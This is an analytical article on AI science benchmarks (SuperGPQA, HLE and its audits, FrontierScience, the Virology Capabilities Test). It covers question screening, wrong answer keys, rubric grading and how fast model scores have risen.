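When SuperGPQA was released, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 61.8% on it and about 72% on GPQA Diamond. About half of that gap came from the number of options. SuperGPQA has ten options per question and GPQA Diamond has four, so lucky guesses raise a SuperGPQA score less. After correcting for guessing, the scores are about 57% and 62%. The corrected SuperGPQA score may still be too high, since some of the benchmark's answers can be inferred from the options.

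SuperGPQA's main advantage is its size, which makes scores more precise. DeepSeek-R1's score has a standard error of 0.3 points, compared with 3.2 on the Diamond set. Three versions of GPT-4o from May, August and November 2024 scored 39.8%, 41.6% and 44.4% on SuperGPQA. These differences are too large to be luck, though gaps that small would mean little on the Diamond set. The advantage disappears for a single subfield, where a score on 50 questions has a standard error of about seven points.

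### Testing questions on models instead of people

HLE got its questions through a competition. Its makers, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The $500,000 total comes to $200 per public question, about what each GPQA question cost to write and test. Most accepted questions won no prize, but anyone who contributed one could become a co-author of the paper.

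The result was much broader than GPQA. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, and biology and medicine, physics, and chemistry together account for 27%. About 14% of the questions include an image. Only 24% are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer.

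Contributors had to test each question on leading models of late 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could qualify even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. Reviewers and organisers then chose about 6,000 of these, from which they drew the public questions and a private set.

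A non-expert's failure mainly shows that a question is hard to look up, whereas o1's failure shows only that the question was too hard for o1, for whatever reason. A model released six months later may find it easy. Keeping only questions that the screening models failed also lowers those models' scores. Phan and colleagues write that low scores on HLE are partly by design, and they warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

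The HLE models also answered without searching, so the organisers ran a separate check after release. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it, and removed any whose answers people could easily find. This check is the closest HLE comes to GPQA's non-expert test, but it probably catches fewer questions, because a model may search badly or already know the answer.

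### How the screen favours wrong answer keys

If a contributor writes a good question but records the wrong answer, every model that solves it correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the screen. A question with the right answer recorded passes only if the models can't solve it, so the screen increasingly favours questions with wrong recorded answers as models improve.

HLE's screen could have multiplied the share of wrong answer keys by as much as 5.4 (70,000/13,000), if each of the 70,000 attempts was a different question and every question with a wrong key passed.

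| Wrong keys among all attempts | Wrong keys among the questions that passed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 3% | 16% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 10% | 54% |

The real effect was probably smaller, because contributors could revise a question and try again, and a model will occasionally match a wrong answer key by luck. But even careful contributors make some mistakes, and keeping only the questions that models get wrong raises the share with wrong answer keys.

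GPQA's non-expert test has a much weaker form of the same bias, but GPQA also had two experts answer each question themselves. That step is the most likely to expose a wrong answer key.

HLE's reviewers had a lighter task, which was mainly to check that questions followed the guidelines. Each question got one to three first-round reviews from people with graduate degrees in the field, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full. Contributors also had little reason to doubt their own answers, because a mistake in the answer key produced the result they wanted, a question that no model could answer.

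### The audits of HLE

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues responded with lower figures. They had hired students from leading US universities to solve 200 questions in full, revised or removed questions with problems like those the students found, and then repeated this with another 200. The students, contributors and organisers discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. Phan and colleagues finally estimated that experts would disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

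A similar review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions found a figure of about 18%. It would have been 25% if one expert's dissent had been enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues think this explains most of the difference from the outside audit. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed, which settled the question in the contributor's favour.

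That is a good argument for using several reviewers. Two of their other points are weaker defences. Some answers come from a contributor's own experiments and are hard to confirm from published work. The contributor may well be right, but a model that disagrees may be right too, and an outsider can't tell. Some multiple-choice questions require choosing the most plausible option. Outside reviewers misunderstood this and looked for proof that the option was true, and a strong model could make the same mistake.

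Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 public questions. Experts first judged each question and answer as written, with eight attempts by each of several AI models as supporting evidence, and accepted 668 without changes. Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs for questions that seemed fixable, and a third group chose or combined the repairs to produce 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the right specialism.

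Many revisions changed only the written explanation, which has no effect on scores, so the figures don't mean that 73% of HLE is wrong. Zhai and colleagues don't state in their main results how many revisions changed the question or the answer, but the scores make an estimate possible.

| Model | All text-only questions, before and after | Questions with a changed problem or answer, before and after |
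|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% to 48.2% | 19.0% to 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% to 46.8% | 20.0% to 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% to 43.3% | 14.4% to 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% to 36.4% | 7.9% to 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% to 29.0% | 8.3% to 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Some of the changes only repaired symbols or notation, so the share of questions with a wrong answer was smaller.

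Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first stage, more than 92% of the problems were well posed, but 38% of the answers were wrong. One answer key placed the damage that had paralysed an eye nerve in the wrong part of the brainstem. If questions in these fields failed the first stage as often as HLE questions in general, about 28% of all biology and medicine answers were wrong, close to FutureHouse's estimate. In chemistry, 73% of the problems and 67% of the answers were valid, and the most common faults in the problems were notation errors.

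The repaired questions were also easier than the rest for both models. GPT-5.2 got 52% of them right, compared with about 40% of the others, and Grok 4.1 Fast got 43%, compared with about 24%. This would be expected if many of the repaired questions had passed the original screen because of their errors.

Another possible explanation is that some new keys may be biased towards the answers models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues used models to suggest and check repairs, although experts made the final decisions. One reason for concern is that Grok 4.1 Fast was 20 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the original set but only six points behind on the repaired questions. Asking experts to solve the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer would show how much of the improvement is real.

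### A smaller, refined set

The audits imply very different accuracy ceilings for HLE. With 15.4% of the answer keys in dispute, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 85%. If every change Zhai and colleagues made corrected a real fault, the ceiling for text-only questions would be about 74%, or 78% for a model that matched as many of the faulty keys as GPT-5.2 did. The best scores are now close enough to this range for the difference to matter.

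On 22 September 2026 HLE's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question subset. Artificial Analysis describes half of the questions as tests of reasoning and half as tests of knowledge. It gives models one attempt at each question, without tools, and has another model check whether the free-form answer matches the answer key.

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis still gave HLE 12% of the weight in its Intelligence Index, twice as much as GPQA. HLE-Diamond has since replaced HLE in the index, and HLE is now listed as a legacy test alongside GPQA, which came out 14 months earlier.

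By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. The eight-point gap between the first two is about four times its standard error, so the set can still separate the best models. That may not last if scores keep rising as they have on the original HLE.

### Grading the work as well as the answer

OpenAI designed FrontierScience to cover well-defined problems and tasks closer to research. For the Olympiad part, 42 former medallists and national coaches wrote theoretical problems at least as hard as those in international science competitions. Each answer is a number, a formula or a short phrase. For the Research part, 45 scientists wrote tasks that should take a researcher at least three to five hours.

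*FrontierScience* collected more than 500 Olympiad questions and more than 200 Research questions. It published 100 Olympiad and 60 Research questions and kept the rest private to help detect contamination. Writers had to change or discard questions that OpenAI's own models answered correctly. HLE used the same kind of screen, but *FrontierScience* added a stronger human check by requiring the writer and reviewer to agree.

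Research answers can run to several pages, so each task has a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, with points that add up to ten. GPT-5 awards the points, and an answer needs at least seven to pass.

One chemistry task is to explain how replacing certain nitrogen atoms changes a family of dyes and how chemists make the new compounds. Under its rubric, an answer earns a full point only if it explains how the size of the metal ions in the reaction affects which product forms. An answer that describes the reaction but leaves out the ions gets half a point. The rubric therefore allows credit for sound intermediate steps, which was impossible with GPQA, but a good chemist might lose marks for emphasising other facts.

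| Model | Olympiad part | Research part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | |
| GPT-5 | | 25% |

GPT-5.2's 25% is the share of tasks on which it earned at least seven points, not the share of the work it did correctly. A model could score 25% by earning seven points on a quarter of the tasks and nothing on the rest, while one that earned six points on every task would score 0%. With only 60 tasks, the score also has a standard error of nearly six percentage points.

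GPT-5 graded its own answers and tied for first place. *FrontierScience* reports that models and people gave similar grades when they used the rubrics, but a model may still give higher grades to answers in its own style. The paper also predicts a lower accuracy ceiling for the Research part than for the Olympiad part. The screening should have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they did so well.

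OpenAI concludes that its models can already help with the structured parts of research but are much weaker at open-ended work. The two scores fit that view but don't establish it, because the test's two parts also differ in subject matter and grading. Neither part requires a model to come up with a new hypothesis or work with a real experiment.

### Specialists on their own ground

HLE covers more than a hundred subjects, so it is hard to say whose scores should serve as a human baseline. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues released in April 2025, covers only one field, with 322 questions that combine text and images. The researchers gave each virologist questions that matched their specialisms and let them search the web.

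The virologists scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. The virologists' average isn't directly comparable with the 65% that experts scored on GPQA, because the virology test gives credit only for answers that identify every true statement in a list and no false ones.

This is a stronger comparison than OpenAI's test of PhD holders on GPQA Diamond, where o1 might have beaten a chemist on physics questions. In the virology test, the researchers largely ruled out such mismatches between experts and questions. The result still applies only to answering questions, and a virologist's job includes a great deal that no written test covers.

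### How quickly models caught up

HLE started with much lower scores than GPQA. o1, which had already passed the experts on GPQA Diamond, got only 8.0% of HLE right.

| Date | Model | HLE score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | No tools |
| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | No tools |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | No tools |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | Text-only questions |
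| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | With tools |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). It is 66 points above o1's, a rise of about 37 points per year, compared with about 20 points per year on GPQA Diamond between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. But HLE scores started near zero and had more room to rise, so it is fairer to compare the share of mistakes that models eliminated.

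| Time since release | GPQA Diamond | HLE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 63% fewer mistakes (o1) | 35% fewer (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| 21 months | 77% fewer mistakes (GPT-5) | 72% fewer (Claude Fable 5.2, with tools) |

By this measure, models made less progress on HLE in its first year, but the difference had nearly disappeared by November 2026. HLE's faulty questions make the progress look slower than it was. If they limit accuracy to 85%, models had by then eliminated about 86% of the mistakes they could fix by getting better at science.

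Tools, by contrast, can raise scores. A model that can search the web and run programs can look up an obscure fact or check a calculation, and web access roughly tripled the HLE score of one Perplexity agent. Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% therefore can't be compared directly with o1's 8.0%, because some of the 66-point rise comes from the tools. This is less of a problem for GPQA's timeline, because searching made little difference to the scores of the agents tested on it.

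The questions seem to have been hard for models of that generation in general, since Claude Sonnet 4, which had no part in the screening, scored 7.8%. The screening could also have contributed to the low starting point, because contributors had to write questions that o1 and other models got wrong. But if that were the main reason, a new model should have scored much higher.

### Whether the format is obsolete

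Burnham argues in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that writing harder questions of the same kind is no longer enough. Classic benchmarks, of which GPQA is his main example, have text-only questions that are easy to grade, that take an expert a few hours at most, and that experts answer better than models. He thinks new benchmarks have to give up at least one of these features, which will make them slower and more expensive to build.

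Adding images is the easiest way to make questions harder. Burnham's colleagues laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got about 40% right, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. However, images alone don't guarantee that a test will stay hard for models. The virology questions also included images, and o3 was already outscoring the specialists in spring 2025.

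Tasks can also be much longer. Burnham suggests playing a long series of card games that requires learning from one game to the next, or writing a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer) as good as those in use now. A model can't do well at these by getting one difficult inference right.

A third option is to use tasks that are hard to grade, as the Research part of FrontierScience does. Burnham would rather rely on existing human judges than write new rubrics. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same standards as the students' work. He proposes similar tests with scientific conferences, law reviews and short-story contests. Grades would then not depend on one expert's list of points, but judges are slow and their tastes differ.

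Finally, a benchmark can use tasks that no person has completed. Epoch AI has collected unsolved mathematics problems for which a program can check a proposed solution. Optimisation tasks are similar, since a model can keep making a program faster after beating the best human version. These tasks need no answer key, which avoids most of the difficulties described above. Anthropic reports that its newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, so such tests are now within reach.

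SuperGPQA kept all four features, as did most of HLE, and models reduced their mistakes on HLE almost as fast as on GPQA. This supports Burnham's argument, although errors in HLE itself and the use of tools make the comparison rough.

Burnham still sees a use for reasoning tests. When a model fails at a long, realistic task, the result doesn't show whether it reasoned badly, misread a file or lost track of the goal. A short question isolates one of those possibilities. Small models are also far from saturating the older sets. Many still score below 60% on GPQA Diamond, and a developer can run all 198 questions for a few dollars or less.

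Short questions can also measure reliability instead of difficulty. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. It groups them into families of four and tests whether models succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related versions.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% under the stricter test. Part of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still useful to anyone who plans to rely on a model every day. The same approach would work on GPQA's sound questions, since a model that usually answers a question correctly may not do so every time.
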